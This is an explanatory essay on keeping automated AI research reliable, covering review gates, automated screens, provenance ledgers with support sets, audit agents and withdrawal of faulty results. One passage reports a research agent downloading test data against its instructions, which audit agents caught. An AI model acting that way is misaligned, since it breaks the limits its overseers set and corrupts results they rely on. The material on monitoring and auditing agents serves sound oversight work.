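Database designers worked out long ago what happens when one process uses another's unfinished work, and the standard text is *Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems* by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987). A transaction is a group of reads and writes that must take effect as a whole or not at all. It ends by committing, which makes its changes permanent, or by aborting, which removes them.

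Suppose transaction A adds $500 to an account that holds $100. Before A commits, transaction B reads the balance of $600 and records a $400 payment, and transaction C reads that payment and orders goods. Then A aborts. This undoes the $500 deposit, so the database also has to abort B, which relied on the deposit, and C, which relied on B, in what is called a cascading abort.

Two rules limit the damage. Suppose transaction $j$ reads something that transaction $i$ wrote. Write $r_j$ for the time of that read, and $c_i$ and $c_j$ for the times at which the two commit. A database is recoverable if

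$$c_i < c_j,$$

which means that nobody can make work permanent before the work it relies on is permanent. It avoids cascading aborts if

$$c_i < r_j,$$

which means that nobody can even read uncommitted work. The second rule implies the first, because a transaction reads before it commits. Under the second rule, cancelling A never forces the database to cancel anything else, but B has to wait for A.

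In research, reuse corresponds to reading, human approval to committing, and withdrawal to aborting. If the laboratory in the overnight case had banned the reuse of unapproved results, the agents would not have used the filter between 11 p.m. and 9:30 a.m., when the researcher rejected it, and there would have been nothing to repair. Under the looser rule of recoverability, the agents could have used the filter all night, but nobody could have approved or released the resulting work before approving the filter.

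The strict rule slows down long chains of work most. If each experiment takes two hours and each review takes four, ten experiments that each build on the last take 56 hours instead of 20. The laboratory may still run almost as many experiments in total, because agents can work on unrelated questions while they wait.

When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading each other's results on sycophancy, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%. But they ran each version once, and the complete system, which allowed sharing, scored 29.4% in another of their comparisons, so chance may explain much of the difference. A gate that only delays sharing should reduce performance less than a ban.

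The analogy is imperfect because a database commit is final, whereas an approved result can still turn out to be wrong. By then, agents may have built on it with more confidence than they would have had in an unreviewed post. The strict rule prevents cascades only from results that reviewers reject. A database also controls every read, but agents with local copies of a forum can read whatever is in their sandboxes, so unreviewed results have to be held back before the forum is copied.

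A laboratory can also limit what a result may be used for instead of blocking it. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) describes a system in which evidence moves through five stages, from a completed run to an audited claim. An early pilot can suggest the next experiment but can't support a general conclusion. In one project on image data, a small test looked promising, but the system blocked broad claims because the larger experiments were still missing. The paper doesn't compare the system's results with those of other systems, so it is unclear how much these limits improve the research.

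### When a chain of unreviewed results gets too long

A laboratory could also let agents build on unreviewed results but limit the depth of each experiment, meaning the number of unreviewed results in the longest chain it depends on. A limit of zero is the strict database rule, under which agents can use only reviewed results, and having no limit is equivalent to an open forum.

Even a generous limit changes how a cascade grows. In the simple cascade model, each result gains $r$ new uses per cycle on average. After $n$ cycles, the expected number of dependents exactly $j$ steps from a faulty result is $\binom{n}{j}r^j$. If the faulty result itself rests only on reviewed work, a depth limit of $d$ leaves

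$$D_d = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\binom{n}{j}r^j$$

dependents. For a fixed limit, this grows like a power of $n$ instead of exponentially. At $r = 0.3$ and with two-hour cycles, a faulty result has about 22 dependents after a day with no limit, but between nine and ten with a limit of two. After two days, the limit keeps the number at 32, while an unlimited cascade would have reached the cap of 216.

When a chain reaches the limit, a human should start checking at the bottom, because an error there may make it unnecessary to check the rest. Only that chain has to wait. The best solution in the Agora run was a chain of 73 modules, so a limit of five would have stopped it about 12 times in nearly 12 days. A reviewer would have to understand up to six modules at each stop, which could be hard to do about once a day.

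A depth limit does not restrict how many dependents a result can have at each step. On the Hyperspace network, 23 agents reportedly adopted one idea within hours, and all of them could have been a single step from the original. A laboratory concerned about this can also limit the total number of dependents.

### Before a step nobody can undo

In the overnight case, an export gate would have held the 8 a.m. email until a person had checked the figures and whatever they relied on, without delaying the agents. This applies recoverability to research, since agents can use unreviewed results freely but nothing becomes permanent until somebody has approved the work it depends on. The gate wouldn't have stopped the other agents from spending computing time on the filter, or kept an agent from dropping the rival method.

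Using a model to build its successor is also hard to undo, because deleting a faulty model doesn't remove its influence on the next one. The August 2026 study shows how quickly one model can influence another. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct the ten faults in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, by writing training data for it. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

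In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive rejected a pause in AI development but outlined legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

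The wait guarantees that $T$ is at least 60 days for this step, which helps only if people find the model's faults within that time. Amodei's other principles are meant to provide the checks, including risk assessments by the company, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and a government power to block a release or internal use.

Some critics think the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomes the proposal but wants a longer wait. He expects the proposal to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the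 AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent evidence. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day version, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, wholly inadequate.

These critics mostly ask how long the wait would delay dangerous capabilities. The length of the wait itself matters more to a reviewer trying to catch a fault in a new model before it affects the next one. Sixty days of testing could be valuable even if the overall delay is only a few months. But the wait does not address mistakes made by the previous model, which continues to do research in the meantime.

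*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can afford its fixed costs while companies with many small custom models can't. This seems a stronger objection to compulsory audits than to the wait, because the wait would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities.

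### Screening results automatically

If a person has to check every result at every gate, the review queue soon becomes unmanageable. One solution is an automated screen that passes the results that look sound and holds the rest for a human.

Suppose agents produce 100 results, of which 10 are wrong. The screen catches 80% of the errors and wrongly holds 10% of the sound results. It therefore sends 17 results to humans, 8 wrong and 9 sound, and passes the other 83, of which 2 are wrong. At half an hour per result, the reviewers need 8.5 hours instead of the 50 they would need to check everything. Of the results that pass without human review, 2.4% are wrong, compared with 10% before screening.

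Now suppose the screen tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the agents, which cuts its catch rate to 40%. It holds 4 wrong results and 9 sound ones. Of the 87 results it passes, 6 are wrong, three times as many as before.

| | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Results sent to humans | 17 | 13 |
| Wrong results among them | 8 | 4 |
| Results passed | 83 | 87 |
| Wrong results among them | 2 | 6 |
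| Reviewers' time | 8.5 hours | 6.5 hours |

The worse screen also produces a shorter queue, so a manager who looks only at the queue would think the agents had improved or the screen had become more efficient.

Reviewers can only find the real catch rate by checking some of the results that pass. If they check ten at random from each batch of 100, they have about a 23% chance of finding an error with the better screen and a 53% chance with the worse one. One batch gives little evidence of which screen they have, but over ten batches they should find two or three errors with the better screen and about seven with the worse one. The extra checking takes five hours per batch, which uses up some of the time the screen saved.

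Screens are most reliable when they compare a claim with a record. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that rejects a paper if a number in its results doesn't match any logged value. Removing this check raised the number of papers that scored well enough for acceptance from three of ten to five. People then inspected the five and found that three contained numbers that appeared in no record, so the check had kept the acceptance rate down by stopping invented results.

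The same check passed a paper that compared eight ways of testing statistical models and reported exactly zero bias for all of them. The zeros were real measurements, but the experiment had malfunctioned and gave the same output in every condition. A person would probably find eight identical zeros suspicious. In a parallel run, human guidance included an instruction to check whether the methods' results differed, and they did.

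### What gates cost

The clearest drawback is slower research, because checks delay sound results as well as false ones. In the screening example, more than half of the results that wait for a human are sound. If one of them is a real improvement, the agents keep experimenting with an inferior method until it is released. A laboratory may accept this delay, but will find it harder to accept if a competitor has no gates.

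Reviewers also start to approve by habit. At the software company that doubled its output, the number of changes people approved without comment roughly doubled too. Gates that require a decision too often may encourage this. Liu and colleagues tested different amounts of human involvement on ten research topics and counted how many of the completed papers scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Human involvement | Valid papers | Share scoring at least 5 |
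|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 25% |
| Three fixed gates | 10 | 50% |
| Three points before the experiment | 8 | 37.5% |
| Three points after the experiment | 6 | 50% |
| Six chosen points before and after | 8 | 87.5% |
| Approval at every step | 10 | 50% |

Requiring approval at every step did no better than requiring it at three gates. Liu and colleagues think approvals at unimportant stages add noise but no information. The timing of advice also mattered. Early advice reduced an experiment from 240 combinations to a feasible 60. Advice that came late corrected overstated claims but couldn't supply missing evidence.

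The samples are tiny, since 87.5% means seven papers out of eight. People at the six chosen points also gave detailed guidance, such as which hypotheses to pursue, so the improvement may come from good advice rather than from the choice of points. The result is stronger evidence against asking for approval at every step than for any particular set of six points.

Even an attentive reviewer may struggle with the material. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies from Arcadia Impact, in which each automated research run produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often came away with wrong impressions. Important information may also be missing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release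 the random seeds or execution logs that others need to reproduce a run. These figures cover only public releases, and a laboratory may keep more records internally. A gate can at least block a result from going to a reviewer until the logs are attached.

Anthropic's April 2026 study suggests another drawback. Agents performed worse with a fixed sequence of steps than with no prescribed workflow. Wen and colleagues think rigid steps stop agents from adapting their process to the idea they are working on.

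This finding also comes from development logs, and it concerns workflows, which set what an agent does next, rather than gates. A gate can leave the agent free until it wants to share or release something. The August agents had to write a paper and get approval before every run, and their best methods still outscored the ideas of 28 human researchers, although the humans could not revise theirs.

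The finding is a more serious objection to gates before experiments, because the agents without a workflow were the ones that first checked their assumptions with small tests. If every five-minute test needs a contract and three approvals, agents will have a reason to skip the test and go straight to the large experiment. A laboratory could avoid this by exempting runs below a certain size, as long as their results stay in the agent's own sandbox.

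### Choosing which results to hold

These costs are a good argument against holding everything, but they are weaker against holding a few well-chosen results. A laboratory should hold a result when

$$pC > W,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the result is wrong, $C$ is the cost of the consequences if people find out only later, and $W$ is the cost of waiting.

Suppose one result in ten is wrong and a false result gains 22 dependents before anyone reviews it. Rerunning all 22 costs just under $1,000, so the expected cost of releasing the result unchecked is about $97. If a good screen has already reduced the chance of an error to 2 in 83, the expected cost falls to about $23, which would rarely justify delaying a team of agents. But if the result is about to go into a product where an error would cost $100,000, the same 2-in-83 chance has an expected cost of about $2,400, and waiting a few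 hours for a check seems worthwhile.

This suggests checking results selectively, based on how much other work depends on them and whether the next step can be undone. Agents can use a new result freely at first. When it reaches, say, five dependents, the system blocks further uses and sends the result to a reviewer. Irreversible steps always need human approval, even if nothing else depends on the result. Since agents abandon most side branches, many results would never reach the threshold, and reviewers would spend their time on the ones agents rely on.

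The threshold also limits the damage from a popular false result. Such a result can have at most five dependents, or a few more if several agents start experiments at the same moment.

The most obvious gap in this rule is false negatives. Little later work visibly builds on them, so they may never reach the threshold. A laboratory would need to choose some negative results for review by other criteria, such as how promising the method had seemed beforehand.

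Reversibility is also hard to judge in advance. A log file can seem harmless, but somebody may include it in a training set six months later. Counting a result's dependents can also be a poor way to judge its importance, because one decision to cancel a project may matter more than 50 small experiments.

Other errors arise only when results are combined. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a developer that combines many pieces of automated research into one estimate of whether its next model is safe. The agents that produced the research share weights, training and data, so doubts about one piece may apply to many others. According to a post on the same argument, *automated alignment is harder than you think*, the estimate can be dangerously wrong if the developer treats the pieces as independent, even if every piece is correct. A gate that examines results one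 at a time would miss this error because each piece would pass.

The rule also needs an accurate count of dependents. If an agent copies a few lines of code without naming the source, or picks an experiment after watching what others run, as some Agora workers did, the count can stay below five while the result keeps spreading.

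## Recording what depends on what

A laboratory needs a provenance record to count the work that depends on a result, and to list that work if a reviewer rejects the result. Scientific papers already provide half of this record, because each paper lists the earlier work it used. A reviewer who finds a false result needs the other half, a list of the later work that used it. A program can compile that list by searching every item's sources for the false result, but only if every item lists its sources.

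### What the record must hold

Most agent systems log prompts, replies, tool calls and times. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Argonne National Laboratory, argues that even a complete log of this kind leaves out what a scientist wants to inspect. Suppose an agent reports an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points when its own experiment found a smaller one. The claim is in one of the model's replies, the evidence appears only as a file path in a tool's output, and nothing in the log connects the two.

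Under the proposal, the claim gets its own entry with an identifier, a link to the experiment, the exact row and value the claim relies on, and the outcome of any check of the claim against that value. If a reviewer later rejects the experiment, a search finds the claim and every draft that contains it.

To find every dependent in the overnight case, the researcher would have needed a record with at least the following:

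- a permanent identifier for each version of each result, dataset, script and model;
- the step that produced each item and the exact versions that went into it;
- each claim as a separate entry, with its evidence;
- decisions and the reasons for them, including decisions to drop a method;
- every release to someone outside the laboratory.

The record needs to include file versions because agents edit files constantly. If it lists only "filter.py" as the file a model used, and three agents have changed that file since midnight, the researcher can't tell whether the model used the faulty version.

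Yin and colleagues also want systems to keep rejected candidates and human interventions in the log, and to attach each score to the specific item scored instead of to the whole run. They describe a format but don't test whether it helps reviewers.

### Three ways to depend on a result

A single generic "depends on" link would hide differences that a reviewer needs to see. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, defines nine relations between the items in a record. Three of them cover most of what matters here.

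| Relation | Example from the overnight case | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| This was made from that | The 2 a.m. experiments trained on data that the filter had selected | Check whether one item's content is a transformation of the other's |
| This is supported by that | The claim that accuracy didn't change rests on the score in the script's output | Ask whether somebody who accepts the evidence has good reason to accept the claim |
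| This would have been done differently without that | An agent dropped the rival method because of the post | Remove the post, rerun the agent and see whether it chooses differently |

Any of these can hold without the others. If an agent misreads a paper and writes a wrong summary, the summary was made from the paper but the paper doesn't support it. A false note in an agent's memory can lead the agent to run an experiment without being a good reason to run it. An old measurement can support a new claim even if the agent that made the claim never saw the measurement.

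The right repair also differs from case to case. Somebody may have to remake a dataset from a faulty filter. A claim that the faulty score supported may still be sound if other evidence supports it. A person or an agent needs to reconsider the decision to drop the rival method, and no file has to change until they do.

Software can record only some of this automatically. It can log that a step received ten documents, but not that the step relied on just one of them. To show that an agent would have acted differently without a document, somebody has to rerun the step without it or track its influence some other way. Deciding whether a document supports a claim always takes judgement, whether by a person, another model or the agent itself. Wang and colleagues consider the agent's own judgement the least reliable of these, because an agent can cite a source that doesn't support its claim. They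 advise storing with each link how it was established, so that a reader can tell a logged fact from a guess.

### Why simple links are not enough

Suppose an agent makes a claim, C, that a new training method reaches the same accuracy as the old one in half the time. An accuracy test, A, found no difference between the methods, and a timing test, B, found that the new one took half as long. C needs both results because it covers both accuracy and time. Another agent ran a separate trial, D, that measured accuracy and time together and is enough on its own. C therefore rests on (A and B) or on D.

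A simple record would list three links, from A, B and D to C. When a reviewer rejects some of the evidence, a program has to decide from those links whether C is still supported. The obvious rules are to keep C as long as any link remains, or to drop it as soon as any link is removed.

| Evidence lost | Does C still stand? | Keep C while any link survives | Drop C when any link is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
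| A | Yes, because D is enough | Keeps C | Drops C |
| D | Yes, because A and B are enough together | Keeps C | Drops C |
| A and D | No, because B measured only time | Keeps C | Drops C |

The first rule fails in the last row because it leaves a claim in use with no evidence that the method is accurate. The second rule discards sound work in the other two rows.

Adding or removing links can't repair the first rule. If the record has a link from A to C, C survives when A is the only evidence left. If it has no link from A or from B, C ignores both of them. No arrangement of separate links can express that C needs A and B together. Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, give this short proof as the reason to store evidence in groups. (Their system is not the program of the same name that Karpathy released.)

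### Support sets and where they come from

The groups are called support sets. C has two of them, {A, B} and {D}, and it remains supported as long as at least one is complete. Losing A breaks {A, B} but leaves {D}. Losing D as well leaves no complete set, so C is no longer supported, even though nobody has found anything wrong with B.

Kumar and colleagues add a second kind of requirement for things that a claim needs whichever set it relies on. If A, B and D all used the same dataset and the dataset turns out to be corrupted, C should fall although nobody has rejected any of the three tests. A software library or a step that prepares the data can play the same part. Write $\mathcal{S}_C$ for the support sets of C and $N_C$ for everything it needs in all cases. Then C stands exactly when

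$$\big(\text{some } S \in \mathcal{S}_C \text{ has only live members}\big) \ \text{ and } \ \big(\text{every member of } N_C \text{ is live}\big).$$

A piece of evidence is live if nobody has rejected or replaced it, the run that produced it is still valid, and everything it was made from is live too. The last condition means that nothing made from rejected evidence is live, however many intermediate files separate the two.

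Jon Doyle described this idea in 1979 as a truth maintenance system, a component that records the reasons for each conclusion a reasoning program draws. The system labels each conclusion "in" or "out" according to its recorded justifications. When the program withdraws an assumption, the system relabels whatever depended on it. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version instead labels each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to establish it. A program can then work out what would follow from any combination of assumptions without relabelling everything first. C's two support sets are a label of this kind.

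Kumar and colleagues say their support sets are a restricted form of de Kleer's labels. They leave out Doyle's handling of conclusions that hold because something is absent, such as "this is the best method, since no other has beaten it". This omission could matter in research because a new result can overturn such a conclusion without anyone rejecting the old evidence. Kumar and colleagues' system only marks the claim as contested, and only if somebody links the new result to it.

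In the classical systems, the program that drew a conclusion could also record exactly which premises it had used. A language model keeps no such record, so somebody has to supply the links between its conclusions and their premises.

### The Transactional Research Ledger

Kumar and colleagues built the Transactional Research Ledger to apply these ideas. It records runs, evidence, claims, decisions and manuscript statements. Changes to it work like the database transactions described earlier.

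Suppose a reviewer rejects A. The ledger makes a private copy of the whole record and marks A as rejected in the copy. It follows the links from A to any evidence computed from it and stops counting that evidence as live, then recalculates every claim that used any of this evidence. C stays because D is intact, but a claim supported only by A becomes "stale". A decision that cites A goes back to "revisiting", and the ledger blocks any manuscript statement that relies on a stale claim.

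Ordinary code then checks the copy against a fixed set of conditions. For example, every link must point to something that exists, and no settled decision may cite dead evidence. If the copy passes, it becomes the new official record (the commit). If it fails, the ledger discards it and keeps the old record (the rollback). A language model can propose a change but can't override a failed check.

Working on a private copy prevents half-finished repairs to the official record. If the ledger edited that record directly and crashed midway, a claim could be marked stale while the sentence based on it was still cleared for publication.

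When two agents work on copies at the same time, the second to finish could overwrite the first one's changes. The ledger therefore rejects a copy if the official record has changed since the agent took it, and the agent has to redo its change on the current version. In 500 trials with two simultaneous changes, a system that saved the latest version lost one of the changes every time, while the ledger, with one retry, always kept both.

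The last step is an export gate, which lets a manuscript leave the system only if every statement registered in it relies on claims that still have support. The gate checks the record and doesn't evaluate the science. The ledger can confirm that a file is unchanged, that a run finished and that a checker gets the same number from the saved output. The faulty filter would probably have passed these checks, as well as EviBound's gates.

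The ledger also stores a digital fingerprint of each version, which makes tampering easier to detect. In a test, it detected all 250 partial alterations, but someone with full write access could rewrite the entire history along with its fingerprints.

### What happens when links are missing

Kumar and colleagues tested the ledger on 300 artificial research histories, each with eight claims, about 14 pieces of evidence and a few decisions. A program generated the histories, so the researchers knew the correct links. They rejected pieces of evidence and counted the manuscript statements that had lost their support but stayed admissible, meaning the export gate would still have let them through.

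With complete records, a ledger that used support sets left no invalid statement admissible across 815 rejections that should have changed something. When the ledger used separate links instead, 78.7% of invalid statements stayed admissible. The test favored support sets, though, because the researchers included many claims that separate links can't represent. A third version found everything the rejections affected but updated nothing, so all the invalid statements stayed admissible.

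The researchers also tried flagging everything downstream of the rejected evidence, a rule they reconstructed from another system, EviGraph. This rule caught every invalid claim but wrongly flagged 30.3% of the sound claims that had an alternative support set.

They then damaged the records on purpose, using 100 histories for each kind of damage.

| Damage to the record | Invalid statements that stayed admissible |
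|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5% of true links missing | 17.2% |
| 10% missing | 24.2% |
| 30% missing | 54.7% |
| 50% missing | 80.9% |
| All joint requirements flattened into separate links | 57.1% |
| 10% false extra links | 23.4% |
| 30% false extra links | 61.2% |

Small gaps do a lot of harm because a rejection often has to pass through several links to reach a statement, and one missing link stops it. If a statement is three links away from the false result and each link has a 5% chance of being missing, the chance that all three are present is $0.95^3$, or about 86%, so the rejection doesn't reach the statement 14% of the time. If each link has a 10% chance of being missing, that rises to 27%. This is only a rough illustration, but the results are of a similar size.

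Flattening means recording "C needs A and B" as "A supports C" and "B supports C". Each piece of evidence then appears to be enough by itself, so C still looks supported if either A or B is withdrawn. Counting links doesn't reveal the error, because A and B are both still linked to C.

False extra links do harm in the same way. If an agent read a background article while working on C and lists it as supporting evidence, the article becomes a support set of its own. A reviewer can then reject A and D, and the record will still show C as supported, by an article that never tested the method. In this experiment, 10% extra links were about as harmful as 10% missing ones. An agent told to be thorough might list everything it read as support, which could make its record less safe. It would do better to record background reading separately from supporting evidence.

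These histories were all synthetic, with an arbitrary mix of claims, so the percentages don't predict how many false statements would get through in a real laboratory. The results are better evidence for the mechanisms, particularly that protection fails faster than links go missing.

The closest thing to a realistic test used 13 real corrections from nine scientific software projects. One correction had changed a predicted probability from 0.70 to 0.21. In every case, the ledger withdrew support from the claim based on the old output, flagged the outdated reference in a manuscript, and cleared the flag once the new output was in place. But the developers had written the links themselves, so the test doesn't show whether agents would register the right ones. Kumar and colleagues have planned but not run a test with independent agents, at least 60 real corrections, and two annotators who can't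 see the ledger's links. Nobody outside the project has used the ledger in an experiment.

Speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. On a laptop, carrying a change through a graph of 100,000 triples (each made up of one claim, one piece of evidence and one decision) took 0.2 seconds, and the whole revision took 65 seconds. Most of that time went into copying, checking and saving the entire record, which a better design could avoid. At 10,000 triples, several times the number of contributions in the Agora run, a revision takes about two seconds. A result can wait hours for a reviewer, so even a minute adds little to the intervention latency.

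### How well agents record their own evidence

If people had to register every link, they would become the bottleneck again, so agents will probably write most of the record. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) tested how accurately they do it. Claude Sonnet turned 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of them from papers since retracted, into a knowledge graph, a network of facts that other agents can search. It recorded individual facts, merged different names for the same thing, and wrote short summaries of related groups. Each time it created a merge or summary, it also had to list that item's support sets.

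Choudhary tested these labels by deleting some of the evidence and asking the model, five separate times, whether it would still reach the same conclusion from what was left. One test deleted the retracted papers, and the other deleted every fact that used a relation judged unsound. An item counted as alive if the model said yes at least four times, and as dead if it said yes at most once. The label was right if it predicted that outcome.

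| Item and type of label | Correct after removing retracted papers | Correct after removing an unsound relation |
|---|---|---|
| Merged names | 68% | 85% |
| Summaries, one list for the whole text | 33% | 36% |
| Summaries, one list per sentence | 100% | 88% |

The labels on whole summaries were wrong about two-thirds of the time, and every error kept a summary that should have been removed. The cause was the same flattening that made the ledger fail. The model had listed evidence for each sentence, but the system stored it all in one list and treated each entry as enough to support the entire summary. The system could therefore keep a five-sentence summary when only one sentence still had evidence.

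When the model wrote a separate list for each sentence, the labels were at least about as accurate as those for merged names. The system could also remove only the dead sentences, which saved at least part of 33 of the 35 affected summaries. But under this rule the model wrote 857 sentences averaging seven words, compared with 181 averaging 16 before. Short, separate claims are easier to trace, but they may make a worse summary for a reader trying to understand the topic.

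The samples are small. The 33% figure comes from two correct labels out of six, and only the comparisons for the second deletion include more than 20 summaries. Choudhary therefore repeated the test with ten random deletions. In that test, labels on whole summaries wrongly kept dead content 41% of the time, compared with 18% for merged names. All the models came from Anthropic, and the size of the problem varied between them. The test also measures what the model would conclude rather than what the sources justify, so an item counts as alive if the model can supply the missing facts from memory.

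Even imperfect labels were much better than none. Systems of this kind usually delete only the facts taken directly from a retracted paper. After that cleanup, 28% of test searches still returned material that should have been deleted, down from 32%. Following the model's labels cut this to 0.8%. Deleting every affected summary regardless of its label, while still following the other labels, cut it to 0.4%.

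A laboratory that doesn't keep such labels can't recover them later by rebuilding the graph without the bad papers and comparing the two versions. When Choudhary built the graph twice from identical abstracts, 29,475 items appeared in one version but not the other. Removing the retracted papers changed only 6,248, so random variation would hide the effect of the retraction. Writing labels for the whole graph would have cost about 30 cents.

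### Searching the record for errors

A record that covers weeks of automated research is too long for a person to read. The DiscoveryAgent system, built at Stanford and other institutions (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, *DiscoveryAgent*, 2026), gives part of the reading to audit agents. The system saves every question, report and version of the code in order. An audit agent can search this whole record to find where a claim came from, but in its usual mode it can't change anything.

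Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the system's report on a project to classify variable stars and corrupted 25 of them so that the results looked better. Some changes raised a number, while others removed a warning or described a check that had never happened. An auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol then had to find the corrupted claims. If $P$ is the share of its accusations that were right and $R$ is the share of corrupted claims it caught, the score is

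$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Across five sets of corruptions, the auditor averaged 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. Calling all 50 claims corrupted would have scored 0.67, so the low score doesn't mean that the auditor was guessing. It could answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss, and without the record it had little basis for calling a claim corrupted.

How a system organises its record also affects how well an auditor can check it. The same auditor did worse with the records of two other systems, even though those records usually contained the evidence. In one, the report no longer warned that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors given this report missed the change because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. In the other, the report gave a coverage figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only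 three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found pointed to a different file for the true value.

Half of the claims in this test were false, so a claim the auditor flagged as false was more likely to be false than it would be in practice. If $P$ and $R$ were both 0.965, the auditor would have wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the sound claims. With the same error rates in a batch where only one claim in ten is false, about a quarter of the claims it flagged would be sound. A reviewer could tolerate that, since each flag comes with evidence to check.

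A small study with people points the same way. Eight reviewers had an hour to find 36 errors planted in a paper written from the system's work. The four who had an audit agent found 3.5 each on average, still missing about 90% of the errors, and the four who had only the paper and the code found 0.25. The second group wasn't allowed to use any AI tools, so the study can't separate the benefit of the record from the benefit of having an AI to read the code.

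The audit agents also caught a real mistake. In a project on the effects of protein mutations, one found that the research agent had downloaded the test data against its instructions, and identified the round in which it did so. The researchers went back to the state saved at the end of round five, blocked the source of the data and reran the later rounds. Without the saved states, they might have had to start over.

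### What the record can't show

The planted errors were all places where the report disagreed with the record. Bad research that the record describes accurately produces no such disagreement. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had to identify families of related genes, and it grouped them by the first letters of their names, treating all genes starting with "CD" as related. This undermined the conclusion of the whole round. The method was in the record, but seeing that it made no sense required some knowledge of biology.

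A record can also accurately trace a result to a source that is meaningless. In Choudhary's study, the system saved a message saying that the account had reached its usage limit as if it were the model's answer, then reused it for 1,123 prompts. Two of the resulting graphs contained no extracted facts, although their summary statistics looked normal. A separate check for empty graphs caught the problem. An audit of the model's evidence would have treated the usage message like any other answer.

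Missing links are harder to deal with because they don't produce a warning. Kumar and colleagues ran a version of their test in which 40% of the claims were linked to an irrelevant item instead of their true evidence. When they rejected all the true evidence, 40.7% of the claims stayed active, but the ledger showed no violations and, by its own measure, no escaped invalid claims.

The links most likely to be missing are those that leave no file behind, such as an agent's decision not to try a method after reading in a forum post that it was hopeless. If a reviewer rejects that post and the ledger lists no dependents, the reviewer can't tell whether nobody relied on the post or somebody did without recording it.

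## Withdrawing a result that others have already used

After a reviewer rejects a result, a list of dependents identifies the later work that may be affected, but somebody still has to decide which of it is invalid, redo what is worth saving, and get corrections to people who have already acted on the result. Medical journals have been retracting papers for decades, and their record shows that these steps often go undone.

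### The steps of a withdrawal

We can return to 9:30 a.m. in the overnight case, this time assuming that the laboratory has a complete provenance record. The researcher knows that the test of the filter was invalid, but not yet how much the filter reduces accuracy.

The first step is to freeze reuse by blocking new work from starting on the filter or anything downstream of it. The freeze has to come before the list of dependents, or the list will go out of date while somebody reads it. At the reuse rate used earlier, 0.3 per two-hour cycle, the family of dependents grows by about 14% an hour. A freeze is easy to lift, so the researcher can impose one on a strong suspicion and finish the check afterwards.

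Next, a program lists the dependents by following the recorded links forward from the filter. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which describes a checker for conversations between language models, proves that removing a withdrawn item and everything this kind of search finds leaves the rest of the record intact. The proof doesn't cover unrecorded links.

The items on the list are only suspected of being invalid, so the third step is to check which ones are. *TRACE* (2026), a system that manages what groups of agents remember, does something similar in two passes. A scanner proposes many pairs in which a later observation might undermine an earlier statement. A verifier then checks against the original observations whether the two are really incompatible. For instance, a traveller's change of destination may invalidate a recommendation tied to the old one, but a later chat about trains doesn't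 affect the itinerary.

The researcher's sorted list might look like this.

| Dependent | How it used the filter | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 a.m. post, on a cheaper way to train | Its claim of unchanged accuracy came from the faulty test | Falls |
| Second 2 a.m. post, comparing two training settings | Both settings were tested with the filter on | Must be rerun, since the better setting may still be better |
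| Model trained at 5 a.m. | It uses the setting that won that comparison | Waits for the rerun |
| Decision to drop the rival method | The filter seemed to make the method pointless | Stands if a human-checked failure already justified it |

The last step is to repair the results in the order they were produced. The researcher first fixes the scoring script and reruns the original test, because all the later results depend on it. If the filter turns out to barely reduce accuracy, the first post may need only a corrected number. The researcher then redoes the comparison of settings and retrains the model last, since a model retrained earlier may use the wrong setting and have to be trained again.

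The amount of work in a repair depends on how many items need a rerun. Separate branches can be repaired at the same time, so the time it takes depends on the longest chain. Five two-hour experiments that each build on the previous one take ten hours to redo, however many computers the laboratory has.

Restoring all the files as they stood at 11 p.m. would be simpler because, as Choudhary points out, a store that keeps old versions can rewind to any of them without tracking what depends on what. But the laboratory would lose the night's valid work along with the filter.

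### EviGraph's way of repairing a chain

*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that carries out most of these steps on its own work before writing a paper. It stores a project as a graph with six kinds of entry: the problem, a gap in earlier research, a hypothesis, an experiment, a finding and a claim. Each link has its own test. For example, the hypothesis must address the gap, and the experiment must be able to disprove the hypothesis. A finding must match the records of a valid run, and a claim can't be broader than its findings.

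A language model searches the graph for the earliest entry that fails a test, which Ren and colleagues call a weak node. The system puts this node in a repair group with every later entry whose content depends on it. It deletes those later entries, repairs the weak node, and regenerates the deleted entries in order.

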